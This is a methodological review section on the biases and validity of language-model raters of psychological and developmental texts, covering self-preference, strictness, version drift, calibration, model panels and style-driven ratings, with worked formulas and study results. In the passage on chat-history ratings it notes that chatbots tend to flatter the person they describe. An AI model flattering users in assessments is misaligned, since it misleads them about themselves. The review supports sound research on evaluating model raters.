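### Preference for a model's own text

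Self-preference is a model's tendency to rate its own output, or output from related models, more favourably than equally good text from elsewhere. Awuni and colleagues note that early work on model judges in 2023 had already reported it. Those measurements were hard to interpret, since a strong model may prefer its own answers because they are better.

Later studies therefore compared each judge's verdicts with those of other models, as *Beyond the Surface* (2025) did, or with answers known to be correct. But a model that answered a question wrongly probably can't tell which answers to that question are right, so it may choose its own wrong answer simply because it is unsure.

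Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, controlled for a judge's uncertainty about the correct answer by replacing the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. Judges often favoured that answer too. Uncertainty accounted for about 90% of the self-preference that earlier methods had measured, and only about half of the earlier results remained statistically significant.

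Model raters do seem to somewhat prefer text from related models. Awuni and colleagues compared how much support each family's answers received from a judge of the same family and from the other three judges. All the judges rated the same answers, so differences in quality cannot explain the result. Judges gave their own family 6.7 percentage points more support on average, ranging from 3.4 to 8.4 points across the four families. Familiar wording may explain much of this. The judges assigned about twice as much probability to each word or word fragment in their own family's text, and adjusting for this reduced the estimated preference by 61%.

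Scoring texts one at a time weakens self-preference but does not eliminate it. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, asked models whether answers met criteria that a program could check, such as containing no commas. They then compared how often each model wrongly passed its own failures with how often it wrongly passed those of unrelated models. On simple instructions, most models were 0% to 50% more likely to pass their own, and the difference was statistically clear for only two of the twelve. On code, GPT-5 was 20 times more likely to pass its own failures, but it judged 97% of the code tests correctly, so this ratio compares rare errors. A model may well also miss a fault in code for the same reason it made the fault. Pombal and colleagues did not use Roytburg's control.

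A model's rating can depend more on what it is told about the author than on the text. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) had ten models choose story ingredients from a fixed list, then rate their own and each other's selections from 1 to 7. The wording of each ingredient was fixed, so no model could recognise its own style. Without labels, self-preference disappeared once the analysis accounted for the quality of the selections and excluded two models that used hardly any of the scale. But labelling a selection "your own" instead of "another language model's" raised its score by about 0.4 points, whether or not the label was true.

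In developmental coding, people normally write the texts, so self-preference should rarely arise. It becomes relevant if participants write with a chatbot's help or if researchers test a model rater on invented characters, as Xiao and colleagues did with Gemini. In *Consistently Good vs. Occasionally Great* (2026), a model scored teaching assistants' feedback lower than human raters did, and model-written feedback higher. But the direction isn't always predictable. In *Measuring Self-Rating Bias in LLM-Generated Survey Data* (2026), a model rated its own survey answers slightly lower than the ratings they were meant to express.

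The prompt should omit any information about who wrote the text, and a model should not rate text written by models from its own family. Researchers studying human development should also ask participants whether they used a chatbot.

### Strictness

Strictness is the largest known bias in single-text scoring. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had 12 models score 2,377 student essays, most of them three times. The main set contained 977 Portuguese practice essays for Brazil's national school-leaving exam, scored from 0 to 1,000. The other essays were in English.

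On the Brazilian essays, scores from the most lenient model, Llama 3.3 70B, averaged 30 points above the human scores, and scores from the strictest, Claude Sonnet 4.6, averaged 189 points below them, a gap of 219 points. The correlations with the human scores did not reveal these differences, because they were between 0.47 and 0.56 for every model.

The human scores came from unidentified markers on websites that mark practice essays, so it is uncertain how strict the models were by the exam's own standard. This does not affect the differences between models. Two trained people had scored every English essay, and they differed on average by at most 1% of the score range, while the models differed by 15% to 33%. A range across eleven models is bound to be wider than one between two people, but the models' standard deviation, which allows for this, was still 8 to 15 times as large.

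In Sunkavalli's analysis of the Brazilian scores, differences in strictness between models accounted for 16.7% of the variance, disagreements between models about particular essays for 14.3%, and variation between repeated runs for only 7.8%. Nine of the 12 models reached a reliability of 0.80 with a single run, and the other three needed two. But even when three runs were averaged, the best model came closer to a trained human's scores than a second trained human did on only one of the four English essay sets.

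A model's strictness can change with the instructions it is given. When Sunkavalli reworded the instructions, the order of the models from lenient to strict hardly changed in Portuguese but changed considerably in English. Asking for one overall score instead of five separate ones shifted some models by more than half a standard deviation of the human scores. A strictness estimate made with one coding scheme or prompt therefore cannot be used to correct ratings made with another.

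Strictness can also depend on the text. In *PsychAgent* (2026), Gemini 3's average score for the work of several AI counsellors differed from one human rater's by only 0.02 points, but it scored one of those counsellors 0.17 points lower than the human did. Researchers who compare groups of people should check strictness within each group, because a difference in strictness between groups would look like a difference in development.

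The test itself is easy. Human coders and the model rate the same texts, and the researcher calculates the average difference in levels.

### Bunching on part of the scale

Some raters avoid the ends of a scale and give most texts similar scores, a bias known as central tendency. *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters* (2026) cites several studies that found it in model judges. The scores can also cluster away from the middle of the scale. In Chae and colleagues' experiment, Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral Large 3 gave at least 81% of their ratings on every criterion to two neighbouring scores on a seven-point scale, and their overall averages were about 5.5 and 6.

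Checking whether a model scores weak texts too high and strong texts too low exaggerates bunching, because of regression to the mean. An essay with a very high human score often owes part of it to a lucky error, so almost any second rater would score it lower. On the Brazilian essays, Sunkavalli's models scored the weakest fifth 62 points above the human scores and the strongest fifth 216 points below them, and these gaps partly reflect that effect.

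Sunkavalli ran a fairer test on the English essays, grouping them by one person's scores and comparing the models' scores with those of the other person, whose errors were independent. Bunching remained on two of the four essay sets, disappeared on one and reversed on the fourth, a set of long stories, so researchers need to test for it on their own material.

Bunching of ratings toward the middle of the scale is a serious risk in developmental coding because so few texts are at the extreme levels that it lowers agreement only slightly. Comparing the spread of the model's ratings with that of the human ratings gives a first sign of bunching, and recall for the highest and lowest levels measures how many of the texts at those levels the model identifies correctly.

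Ratings with a wider spread are not necessarily better. In the survey study, the model's ratings of its own texts had a quarter of the variance of ratings from a separate method based on similarity of meaning. But that method's errors varied about twice as much as the model's, so much of its extra spread was noise.

### Halo

Halo occurs when a rater's general impression of a text influences ratings that should be separate. A rater might give an essay a higher mark for spelling because it argues well. Good writers tend to be good at several things, so a correlation between criteria does not by itself establish halo. Sunkavalli used a statistical model to remove each essay's overall quality, each rater's strictness and each criterion's difficulty from the scores, then measured how strongly the remaining parts correlated.

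His planned comparison suggested that models had at least as much halo as people. The average correlation was 0.26 for the models and ranged from nearly 0 to 0.26 for the trained human raters. But the models scored Portuguese essays on five criteria, and the people scored English essays on different criteria.

Sunkavalli then had the models score the same English essays on the same criteria as the human raters, and the result reversed. On one essay set, the median for the models was 0.19, against 0.36 and 0.47 for the two human raters. On the other, it was 0.37, against 0.53 and 0.59. The same human scores had given much lower values in the first analysis, so the statistic is also very sensitive to how it is calculated. Sunkavalli regards the question as unresolved, which seems right, because he ran the second check only after seeing the first result and nobody has yet repeated it.

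Scoring each criterion in a separate call reduces halo, and the evidence for this is stronger than the evidence comparing models with people. When six inexpensive models rescored 125 essays this way, the median halo fell from 0.31 to 0.16, with a decrease in five of the six models.

Developmental coders usually assign one level, so halo between criteria matters mainly for schemes that combine several judgments. Bronlet already guards against it by using a separate prompt for each of the three STAGES questions. A few impressive completions could also raise the ratings of the same person's other completions, which is another reason to rate each completion in a separate call.

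### Version changes

A new version of a model can apply a different standard from the old one, even under the same product name. Sunkavalli compared five pairs of older and newer models on the Brazilian essays, and in every pair the scores shifted by more than chance could explain.

| Change of model | Shift in average score, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to Sonnet 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to Sonnet 4.6 | −133 |
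| Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 | −19 |
| Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 70B to Llama 4 Maverick | −71 |

The two Sonnet updates went in opposite directions, so past updates do not help predict the next one. Sunkavalli had expected strictness to change while agreement with people stayed the same, but weighted kappa, which measures that agreement, also changed measurably in four of the five cases. The models all ran on one company's servers, and some of the shifts may come from changes in the server software rather than in the models.

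These shifts are especially dangerous in studies that follow people over time. If a researcher scored the first interviews with Sonnet 4.5 and the follow-ups with Sonnet 4.6, a group that had not changed could appear to have regressed. The safest solution is to score all the texts with one version, but that isn't always possible. For example, the provider withdrew Sonnet 4 from Sunkavalli's account partway through his study.

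He therefore tested a simple monitor, in which the researcher scores a fixed set of texts with both versions of the model and tests whether the average difference is zero. With 20 essays, each scored three times, the monitor detected four of the five shifts at least 86% of the time. Detecting the 19-point shift between the two Opus versions took about 100 essays.

The number of texts depends on the smallest shift that would matter. For an 80% chance of detecting it, a good approximation is:

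number of texts = (2.8 × standard deviation of the differences / smallest important shift)²

If the gap between two model versions' ratings of the same text typically differs from the average gap by 0.3 of a stage, detecting an average shift of 0.2 of a stage takes about 18 texts, and detecting a shift of 0.1 takes about 71. The texts should cover all the levels, because a new version might be stricter only at the top of the scale.

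### Calibration on human-scored texts

Calibration corrects a model's scores using a set of texts that people have also scored. The simplest method subtracts the average difference between the model's scores and the human coders' scores from each model score. *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* (2026) recommends a small human-scored set for this purpose and warns that the bias can differ between criteria.

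Sunkavalli tested several methods on Brazilian essays that were not used for calibration. The table gives the typical error, averaged over the 12 models.

| Method | Human-scored essays used | Typical error, in points |
|---|---|---|
| No calibration | 0 | 191 |
| Subtract the average difference | 10 | 167 |
| Subtract the average difference | 30 | 162 |
| Subtract the average difference | 100 | 160 |
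| Straight-line adjustment | 100 | 154 |
| Match the whole distribution of human scores | 100 | 178 |

Most of the benefit came from the first ten essays, and going from 30 to 100 added very little on average. A larger set still makes the correction more dependable in any single study, since a sample of ten can be unusual.

The error remaining after calibration is large. The human scores had a standard deviation of about 180 points, so giving every essay the average human score would produce a typical error of the same size. The models did worse than this without calibration and only modestly better with it.

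Sunkavalli attributes the poor result of matching the whole distribution to overfitting, but the low correlations with the human scores are enough to explain it. At a correlation of about 0.52, giving the model's scores the same spread as the human scores produces an expected error of about 176 points. A regression line, which pulls every score towards the average, produces an expected error of about 154. Both results in the table are very close to these values.

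If a model's ratings are bunched, researchers can correct them with a regression line or by matching the spread of human ratings. A regression line gives the smallest average error but bunches the ratings further, so it would assign even fewer people to the highest stages. Matching the human spread restores the number of people at each stage, but it also enlarges the model's errors, and more of the people placed in the top group will not belong there.

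Calibration also changes which texts pass a cutoff. Sunkavalli set a pass mark of 600 for essays scored by Nova Lite, one of the strictest models. Before calibration, 56% of all essays passed on the human scores but failed on the model's. Subtracting the average difference between the model's scores and the human scores, estimated from 100 essays, reduced this to 10% but raised the share of essays that wrongly passed from 1% to 16%. The model therefore still misclassified about a quarter of the essays. A coach who tells clients whether they have reached stage 4 would face the same problem.

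Calibrating total scores cannot correct the model's disagreements with people about particular texts. Subtracting a constant leaves the texts in the same order, so if the model rated a stage 3 text above a stage 4 text, the stage 3 text stays above it. Calibration also cannot recover a distinction that the model never made. If the model gave E5 to both an ordinary E5 completion and an E8 completion, the two will still have the same score after any adjustment. Because calibration moves the ratings towards the human coders' standard, it reproduces any bias the coders share.

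A strict model can be a good choice once it is calibrated. Sunkavalli's published errors suggest that, after removing each model's average difference from the human scores, Sonnet 4.6, the strictest of the 12 models, would have the smallest error, at about 153 points. Llama 3.3 70B would have the largest, at about 181, even though its average score was close to the human average. Researchers should therefore compare models after calibration, on texts they did not use for calibration.

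### Panels of different models

Using several models can reduce errors specific to one model. Pombal and colleagues took a majority vote of five models from different families. On the simple instructions, the vote was at least as accurate as the individual models and had less self-preference, though some remained. The quality of the models mattered more than how many families they came from.

The benefit depends on how far the models make the same mistakes. If each model's errors have variance *v* and the errors of any two models correlate at *c*, the variance of the average of *m* models is:

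variance of the average error = *v* × (*c* + (1 − *c*) / *m*)

If each model's typical error is 0.3 of a stage and the correlation between models' errors is 0.5, averaging five models reduces the typical error to 0.23, and adding more models cannot reduce it below 0.21.

Averaging the ratings of several models does not reduce a bias they share. Eleven of Sunkavalli's 12 models scored the Brazilian essays lower than the human markers did, and the average of all 12 would still be about 88 points too low. The researcher should therefore calibrate each model before averaging the ratings. Every model should also rate every text. Otherwise, a text could get a lower average because a lenient model failed to return a rating.

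The choice of models can decide the outcome. Awuni and colleagues compared panels of different composition with one that weighted all four model families equally, and the composition changed 18.5% of the verdicts. Researchers should choose the panel before they see the results, because otherwise they could, even unintentionally, pick the one that favours their hypothesis.

### Correcting the results for a whole group

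Many studies need an accurate average for a group more than an accurate level for each person. In that case, a random subsample of human-coded texts can correct the result even if individual ratings remain poor. Survey statisticians call this the difference estimator, and a recent family of methods for machine-made labels, known as prediction-powered inference, builds on the same idea:

corrected average = model's average for everyone + average of (human rating − model rating) in the subsample

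Suppose a model rates 1,000 people and their average stage is 3.40. Trained coders rate a random 100 of them, and their ratings average 0.20 higher than the model's for the same people, so the corrected average is 3.60. If the standard deviation is 0.50 for human ratings and 0.35 for the differences between human and model ratings, the standard error of the corrected average is about 0.037, compared with 0.050 using only the 100 human ratings. The model's ratings add as much precision as coding about 85 more people by hand.

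The gain shrinks quickly when the model is inaccurate. On the Brazilian essays, the differences between model and human scores had a standard deviation of about 160 points, compared with 180 for the human scores. At that level of accuracy, 100 human-scored essays and an unlimited number of model-scored ones would give the same precision as about 127 human-scored essays alone. If the differences varied more than the human scores, adding the model's ratings in this way would make the estimate worse.

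The subsample has to be random. If the coders rated only texts on which repeated runs disagreed, the average difference would reflect unusually hard texts and could be quite wrong for the others. A study that compares groups, such as people before and after a training programme, needs a random subsample from each, because the model may rate one group more strictly than the other.

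## Whether the ratings measure developmental level

Calibration brings a model's ratings closer to the human coders' standard, but it can't show that the ratings measure development. To get from "the model matches the coders" to "the score measures developmental level", a researcher has to accept three claims:

1. The coders' labels measure developmental level.
2. The model matches the labels because it responds to the features of the text that the theory counts as developmental.
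3. The match holds for new people and new kinds of text.

### From agreement to validity

The evidence for the coders' labels differs greatly between studies. On Loevinger's test, human-coded levels are related to outcomes such as aggressive behaviour even when intelligence is held constant, and Madl and Cook-Greuter's labels come from a closely related system. The labels that Xiao and colleagues used for real people have much less support. Their raters had brief training and often disagreed, and the participants did not also take Kegan's interview. Even perfect agreement with those labels would therefore not show that a model measures developmental level.

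A model can also match good labels for the wrong reasons. Suppose the coders' labels correlate at 0.70 with people's true developmental level, and the model's ratings correlate at 0.80 with the labels. These two figures leave the correlation between the model's ratings and the true level almost completely open:

possible range = (0.70 × 0.80) ± √((1 − 0.70²) × (1 − 0.80²)) = 0.56 ± 0.43

The correlation could be anything from 0.13 to 0.99. It would be 0.56 if the model reproduced the coders' errors as closely as their correct judgments, and near 0.13 if it had mostly learned the errors, such as a shared tendency to overrate texts with educated vocabulary.

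A model that matches human raters on one kind of text may not match them on another. In Xiao's study, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro placed every invented character correctly but agreed with the human raters on fewer than half of the real people. Madl and Cook-Greuter's scorer did well on 851 protocols, but none were from people below the Self-Aware stage.

### Moral dilemmas and fluent answers

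The most obvious wrong reason for a rating is style. High-stage reasoning is often written in abstract, carefully qualified sentences, so a model might give a high stage to any text written that way. Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence on this in *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, although they set out to study models as respondents, not raters. They gave 13 models six moral dilemmas, including the Heinz dilemma, and asked them to answer directly, step by step, or as a moral philosopher. A model judge then assigned each of more than 600 answers to one of Kohlberg's stages.

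| Kohlberg stage | Models' answers | Typical share of people |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 5% |
| 2 | 1% | 10% |
| 3 | 3% | 15% |
| 4 | 10% | 50% |
| 5 | 55% | 15% |
| 6 | 31% | 5% |

The judge put 86% of the answers at stage 5 or 6, compared with about 20% of people. The exact share is uncertain because a separate breakdown by model would put nearly all the answers at those stages. It shows stage 4 answers from only two of the 13 models, where they made up about 11% of each model's answers.

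Kasat and colleagues call this "moral ventriloquism". They think that training on which answers people find ethically acceptable has taught the models to produce the language of mature moral reasoning without any underlying development. Alternatively, the judge may have scored principled-sounding language as principled reasoning, or it may have applied the scheme correctly. Kohlberg's coders score the reasons given, so an answer that derives a duty from universal rights meets the criteria whoever wrote it.

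The stage distribution can't distinguish between these explanations. The human percentages come from earlier research, and the model judge never scored those people's answers. An easy test would be to give the judge ordinary people's answers to the same six dilemmas. If it also put most of those at stages 5 and 6, its ratings would be far too high.

The stage ratings also correlated at 0.61 with semantic density (roughly, how much meaning an answer packs into its words) and at 0.55 with sentence complexity. A judge that rewarded elaborate language would produce these correlations, but so would an accurate judge if stage 6 reasoning takes more elaborate language to express. Because nearly all the answers were at stage 5 or 6, the correlations mostly reflect the difference between those two stages. They don't show that style can raise the rating of a stage 3 answer to stage 5.

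However, the same paper also compares averages for the 13 models and concludes that linguistic elaboration does not predict stage. With only 13 models, a correlation has to reach about 0.55 to be statistically significant, so this analysis could easily have missed a real relationship.

### The defence of the model judges

The study had no human labels, so Kasat and colleagues checked their scoring by comparing three judges. GPT-4 gave an average stage of 5.42, Claude Sonnet 5.47 and Llama 3 5.35. Similar averages do not show that the judges agreed on individual answers. Suppose two judges each put 58% of answers at stage 5 and 42% at stage 6. Both would average 5.42, but if their choices were unrelated, they would agree on only 51% of the answers, and kappa would be 0. Even if the judges did agree on individual answers, the reason could be that they all give higher scores to the same kind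 of rhetoric.

The researchers anticipate this objection and argue that general leniency in the judges could not explain why each model's stage hardly changed from one dilemma to the next. But a judge that responded to style would produce the same consistency, because a model writes about Heinz in much the same style as it writes about a broken promise.

The researchers also point to a mismatch within some answers, which a lenient judge would be less likely to create. Several models gave reasons at stage 5 or 6 but chose actions that the researchers associate with stages 3 and 4. But Kohlberg's coders disregard the chosen action when they assign a stage. The models' choices also depended mainly on the dilemma. Nearly all the models broke the rule in the trolley problem and followed it in a dilemma about a doctor telling the truth. The mismatch is therefore weak evidence about whether the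 judge rated the reasons correctly.

Another difficulty, which Kasat and colleagues acknowledge, is that Kohlberg's highest stages closely resemble what developers train models to say. As a partial control, they cite Qwen3-30B Coder, a programming model that they say had less training in moral language and scored lower. But it averaged 5.33, higher than the 5.00 averaged by Qwen3-32B, a general-purpose model of almost the same size. They recommend that future work check the ratings against human ones. Without that check, the study can't show whether the judge models mistook trained language for higher-stage reasoning.

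### Newer models' own answers

Xiao and colleagues found a similar pattern on their test of Kegan's stages. They had 29 models complete the 20 stems without playing a character, and Gemini 3.1 Pro rated each set of answers three times. It put 15 at stage 4, four above and ten below. Larger models averaged 3.97 and smaller ones 3.55. Newer models also scored higher, and release date and size class together accounted for about 70% of the variance.

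A different kind of test gave a result in the same direction. In *Projective Psychological Assessment of Large Multimodal Models Using Thematic Apperception Tests* (2026), models told stories about ambiguous pictures, and other models rated the stories on the object-relations scales that Dauphin and Siefert had used. Larger and newer models scored higher, but all the models scored well on understanding relationships and poorly on handling aggression. A rater that rewarded only fluency would presumably have given high scores on both, so these ratings seem to reflect at least some of the content.

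On the Kegan test, part of the difference between older and newer models may come from the length of their answers. Gemini rated GPT-3.5 Turbo at stage 2 because of single-word answers such as "Disappointed" and "Negotiate", which the instructions explicitly allowed. Completing "When a promise is broken…" with "disappointed" gives almost no evidence of any stage. The guide for Xiao's human raters included an instruction to lower their confidence in such cases, but the prompt for the model raters did not.

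Gemini put its own answers at stage 4, below those of GPT-5.5 (4/5) and Claude Opus 4.6 (5), which is some evidence that it didn't favour answers like its own. Without human ratings of these answers, it's impossible to tell how much of the trend reflects more complex reasoning in the text and how much reflects longer or more polished writing.

Xiao and colleagues suggest that a model whose own answers are at stage 4 or above may read other people's answers in the same way and rate them too high. Their results for the invented characters do not support this. GPT-5 Mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, whose own answers Gemini rated at stage 3/4, sometimes rated the characters too high, while Claude Opus 4.6, whose own answers were at stage 5, never did.

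### Stages from chat histories

After the questionnaire, Xiao and colleagues invited participants to have their usual chatbot judge their developmental stage from past conversations, and to report the result. For the 69 people with all three ratings, the average stage was 4.15 when chatbots used the chat history, 3.67 when human raters read the questionnaire, and 3.53 when models read it.

| Ratings compared | Exact agreement | At least a full stage apart | Kappa |
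|---|---|---|---|
| Chat history and human raters | 26% | 41% | 0.02 |
| Chat history and models' questionnaire ratings | 19% | 39% | 0.15 |
| Human raters and models, both on the questionnaire | 44% | 26% | 0.32 |

Calibration could remove the gap of about half a stage between the chatbots' ratings and the human ones, but that gap is only part of the problem. If the kappa of 0.02 is quadratic-weighted, the published averages and spreads imply a correlation below 0.05 between the two sets of ratings. In that case, the chatbots ranked people in an order almost unrelated to the human raters' order, and subtracting a constant from the ratings would not change that.

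Xiao and colleagues attribute the higher ratings mainly to the medium, because people can seem more self-authored in conversation with a chatbot than on a questionnaire. This is plausible, since people often ask chatbots about plans and tasks. When they do, they state goals and give instructions, which a rater could mistake for stage 4 independence.

But the rater changed along with the text. Half of the participants in the main study preferred ChatGPT, about a quarter Claude and a sixth Gemini. The chat ratings therefore came from several models that differed in strictness, while the questionnaire ratings came from two fixed models. Each participant's chatbot was also describing the person it was talking to, and chatbots tend to flatter. The chat history also contains the chatbot's own writing, which may have influenced the rating, and most current models' default answers were at stage 4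 or above on this test.

The questionnaire ratings could also be too low. Participants wrote the first thought that came to mind, which may understate what they can do, and no interview was done to check which rating was more accurate. Missing data add some uncertainty, since nine of 39 ChatGPT responses gave no stage, compared with two of 38 from other chatbots. The published counts are also slightly inconsistent, because 11 refusals among 77 responses would leave 66 ratings, not the 69 reported.

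A better design would cross rater with medium. The same model and the same trained coders would each rate both the questionnaire and an extract from the chats containing only the participant's own words, with nothing to identify the participant. If both the model and the coders gave the chats higher stages, the difference would come from the medium, but if only the model did, it would come from the model.

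### Separating reasoning from style

None of these studies varied the style of an answer while keeping its reasoning fixed, which would directly test whether fluent language gets an answer rated at a higher stage. A researcher could take stage 3 and stage 4 answers and write each in both plain and abstract language. For the question about telling a manager bad news, a plain stage 4 answer might be "She'll be cross. I still think she should know, so I'll tell her." An abstract stage 3 answer might be "Transparency is foundational to our relational culture, and the erosion of her confidence in me would be profoundly destabilising."

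Coders who don't know the purpose of the study should first confirm that the rewriting left the stage unchanged. The model then rates all four versions of many such answers. Here are invented average ratings:

| | Plain language | Abstract language |
|---|---|---|
| Stage 3 reasoning | 3.1 | 3.6 |
| Stage 4 reasoning | 3.7 | 4.1 |

Higher-stage reasoning raises these ratings by an average of 0.55 of a stage, and abstract language raises them by 0.45. The model therefore rates a stage 3 answer in abstract language almost as high as a stage 4 answer in plain language. Its agreement with coders could still be good in a sample where educated people also tend to be at higher stages.

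### Evidence from outside the coding

Another way to test validity is to compare the ratings with measures that do not depend on the same text. None of the studies discussed so far that used models to rate developmental stage has done this, but two studies of other constructs show how it works and what can go wrong.

Ringwald, Taxali and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable, context-sensitive psychiatric assessment with large language models and brief diaries*, asked 108 adults to record a one-minute video each day about that day's most significant event. Most did so for about two weeks. Six models read the transcripts, which averaged 120 words, and scored five kinds of psychological problem from 0 to 100. The models' average scores correlated at 0.42 with participants' own daily reports of the same problem. This is about the usual level of agreement between people's descriptions of their own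 problems and descriptions by others who know them.

Comparisons with clinical interviews were more mixed. The models' ratings correlated with the interviewers' at 0.54 for negative emotion, 0.32 for disinhibition (acting on impulse) and 0.28 for detachment. The correlations were below 0.15 for antagonism and for anankastia (a rigid need for order and control). Ringwald and colleagues note that people's own daily reports of these two problems also didn't match the interviews, so the low correlations may be due to the comparison rather than the models. Still, the interviews provide little evidence that the models measured either problem.

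A positive correlation with the right measure does not establish that a model is rating the intended trait. The models' ratings of disinhibition correlated at 0.32 with interviewers' ratings of the same trait but at 0.50 with the interviewers' ratings of negative emotion, so the models may have been detecting distress as much as impulsiveness. Similarly, ratings that mostly measured how articulate people are could correlate positively with interview-based stage. A model's stage ratings should therefore correlate more strongly with interview-based stage than with verbal ability.

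Ringwald and colleagues also correlated both the models' ratings and people's own reports with 48 other variables, such as attachment style and interpersonal problems, and checked whether the two sets of correlations formed similar patterns. The patterns were most alike for negative emotion and least alike for antagonism and anankastia. In developmental coding, the equivalent would be to compare the model's ratings with human coders' ratings of the same texts. Psychologists have begun to develop standard ways to check model coders. For example, *Evaluating LLM-Based Coders in Psychological Assessment* (Pimentel and Meyer, 2026) proposes a validation framework and applies it to morbid content in the Rorschach inkblot test, meaning responses that describe something as dead, damaged or sad.

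### A scale without human coders

In *Development and validation of large language model rating scales*, Eberhardt, Vehlen and colleagues (2025) tried to measure patients' engagement in psychotherapy without human coders. They had a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, rate transcripts of 1,131 sessions with 155 patients. It answered 120 questions about each part of a session, such as how motivated the patient was, on a scale from 0 to 100. The researchers kept eight questions and averaged the answers.

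Patients with higher scores reported more motivation (a correlation of 0.41), and their therapists saw them as working harder between sessions (0.39). They also had fewer symptoms later in treatment (−0.30), though this could partly be because patients with milder problems find it easier to engage. In sessions where a patient scored higher than usual, they also reported a better relationship with the therapist and more progress in coping.

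Eberhardt and colleagues chose the eight questions partly because the answers correlated with these outside measures, which would normally make the correlations look too strong. To guard against this, they repeatedly chose questions using two thirds of the patients and tested the scale on the remaining third. The correlations still held in the patients not used to choose the questions.

But the choice of questions changed what the scale measures. The original 120 covered motivation, the relationship with the therapist and effort, while most of the final eight concern homework, exercises and practice outside sessions. A patient who talks openly and trusts the therapist but never does the homework would probably score low. The scale's very high internal consistency (0.95) does not show that it still covers all three areas, because three of the eight questions ask about homework in slightly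 different words and should get similar answers.

The same could happen in developmental coding. If a researcher kept only the questions that best predicted leadership performance, the scale might come to measure confidence or ambition. Outside measures can show that a score is useful, but experts still have to check that the questions cover what the theory means by development.

### Length, education and second languages

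Xiao and colleagues say answers to their test unavoidably vary with intelligence, education and verbal ability, although the test is not a measure of any of them. The same is true of any written test of development. Correcting for these traits statistically, like correcting for length, could remove some real differences in development, because education may itself help people develop.

Comparing the model with human coders on the same texts avoids much of this problem. Suppose verbal ability correlates at 0.30 with the coders' ratings and at 0.55 with the model's. The first figure is the average correlation between Loevinger's levels and intelligence. Both rated the same people, so a real link between verbal ability and development can't explain the difference. Unless the coders were much less reliable than the model, the difference would suggest that the model gives verbal skill too much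 weight. A researcher can make the same comparison for answer length and years of education.

Second-language writing needs a separate test, because coders and models could both underrate people who lack the words for a complex thought. Many of Xiao's participants were probably in this position. Bilingual people could complete half of the stems in each language, with the halves swapped for every second person. If their ratings were consistently lower in the second language, the score would partly measure fluency. Native speakers could then translate the answers from both languages, which would show whether the lower ratings came from awkward phrasing or from thoughts people had left out.

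A model can rate text with many errors well enough for some purposes. In the German-language study of engagement, automatic transcription got about one word in four wrong, yet the scores still correlated with the outside measures. A rater can recognise talk about homework despite such errors. They may matter more when rating developmental level, which can depend on a few small words, such as those that distinguish "I should" from "they think I should".

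### Links to established interviews

A new test of Kegan's stages should agree with Kegan's interview. To test this, the same people would take both, and certified coders would score the interviews without seeing the written answers or the model's ratings. The agreement won't be perfect, because both measures contain error. If the reliability is 0.70 for the model's ratings and 0.85 for the interview scores, the expected correlation is at most √(0.70 × 0.85) = 0.77, even if both measure the same thing.

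A moderate correlation could still come entirely from verbal ability. Suppose the model's ratings correlate at 0.45 with the interview scores, and verbal ability correlates at 0.70 with the ratings and 0.60 with the interview scores. The correlation that remains among people of equal verbal ability is:

remaining correlation = (0.45 − 0.70 × 0.60) / √((1 − 0.70²) × (1 − 0.60²)) = 0.05

In this example, the model's ratings add almost nothing to what a vocabulary test would show. If verbal ability correlated at only 0.30 with both measures, the remaining correlation between them would be 0.40, and the interview would give the ratings real support.

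The sample should also include people with similar schooling who are at different developmental stages. Comparing students with experienced executives would make almost any measure of age, education or vocabulary look like a measure of development.

### Change over time

The studies of diaries and therapy sessions show that model ratings can follow changes within a person, which supports using them to measure mood or engagement. But according to developmental theories, people move through the stages slowly and in order. A person's developmental rating should therefore hardly change over two weeks, whatever happened on a particular day, and should rise gradually over years if it changes at all.

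Both predictions are testable. People could first write about several subjects, such as a conflict at work and a family decision, within a short period. Some variation is normal, since one person's answers usually spread over several levels, but if the average were consistently higher when people wrote about work, the model would be responding partly to the topic. The same people could retake the test several years later. More of them should have moved up than down, and few should have skipped a stage.

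Repeated testing introduces new errors. People may write longer answers the second time or remember what the test is about, so the study needs a comparison group of similar people who take the test only at the end. Random error also makes an individual's change hard to see. If one rating has a typical error of 0.3 of a stage, the difference between two ratings has a typical error of 0.3 × √2, or about 0.42. An apparent rise of half a stage is then only slightly larger than the typical error.

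### Published manuals and test texts

A model's training data may include the manual, the test and even the scored examples. *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs* (2025) tested 21 models on four widely used questionnaires. The models could recall questions accurately, apply the scoring and adjust their answers to reach a requested score. None of the four was a developmental test, but the training data could easily include developmental tests too, since Loevinger's and Kohlberg's manuals are published books and Xiao and colleagues print all 36 of Loevinger's stems in their paper.

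Models can legitimately know the rules, because human coders study them too. But a model that has already seen the test texts with their scores can reproduce a label without applying the scheme. The passages from the Experiencing Scale manual carry this risk, and so may Bronlet's 58 sentences from earlier research. Xiao's 83 questionnaires were new when the models rated them, but the researchers say they are releasing their datasets, so later models may have seen the questionnaires.

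Researchers can check for memorised examples by giving the model the first half of a published completion and asking for the rest. An exact continuation is strong evidence that the text was in the model's training data, but a failure is only weak evidence that it wasn't, because a model may have learned the label without being able to reproduce the sentence. Researchers can also ask experts to write new completions with the same reasoning as the published ones but different situations and wording. If trained coders find both sets equally easy to code and the model does much better on the published set, it has probably memorised some of the answers.

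Test-takers can benefit from the same knowledge. When Gemini wrote answers to fit a chosen stage, several models identified the stage every time. Anyone who wants a higher result on an unsupervised online test could ask a chatbot for help, and a model rater could not distinguish the chatbot's reasoning from the test-taker's.

### Groups and individuals

The evidence a score needs depends on how people will use it. Siefert and colleagues, whose trained models came close to expert ratings of relationships in stories, recommend automatic scoring for research. For clinical use, they want further validation and a person to review the ratings. Xiao and colleagues likewise say their test is not valid for high-stakes decisions about individuals.

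A correlation that is useful in research can leave a great deal of uncertainty about one person. If people's true stages have a standard deviation of 0.5, the typical error in predicting a person's stage from the rating is:

typical error = 0.5 × √(1 − correlation²)

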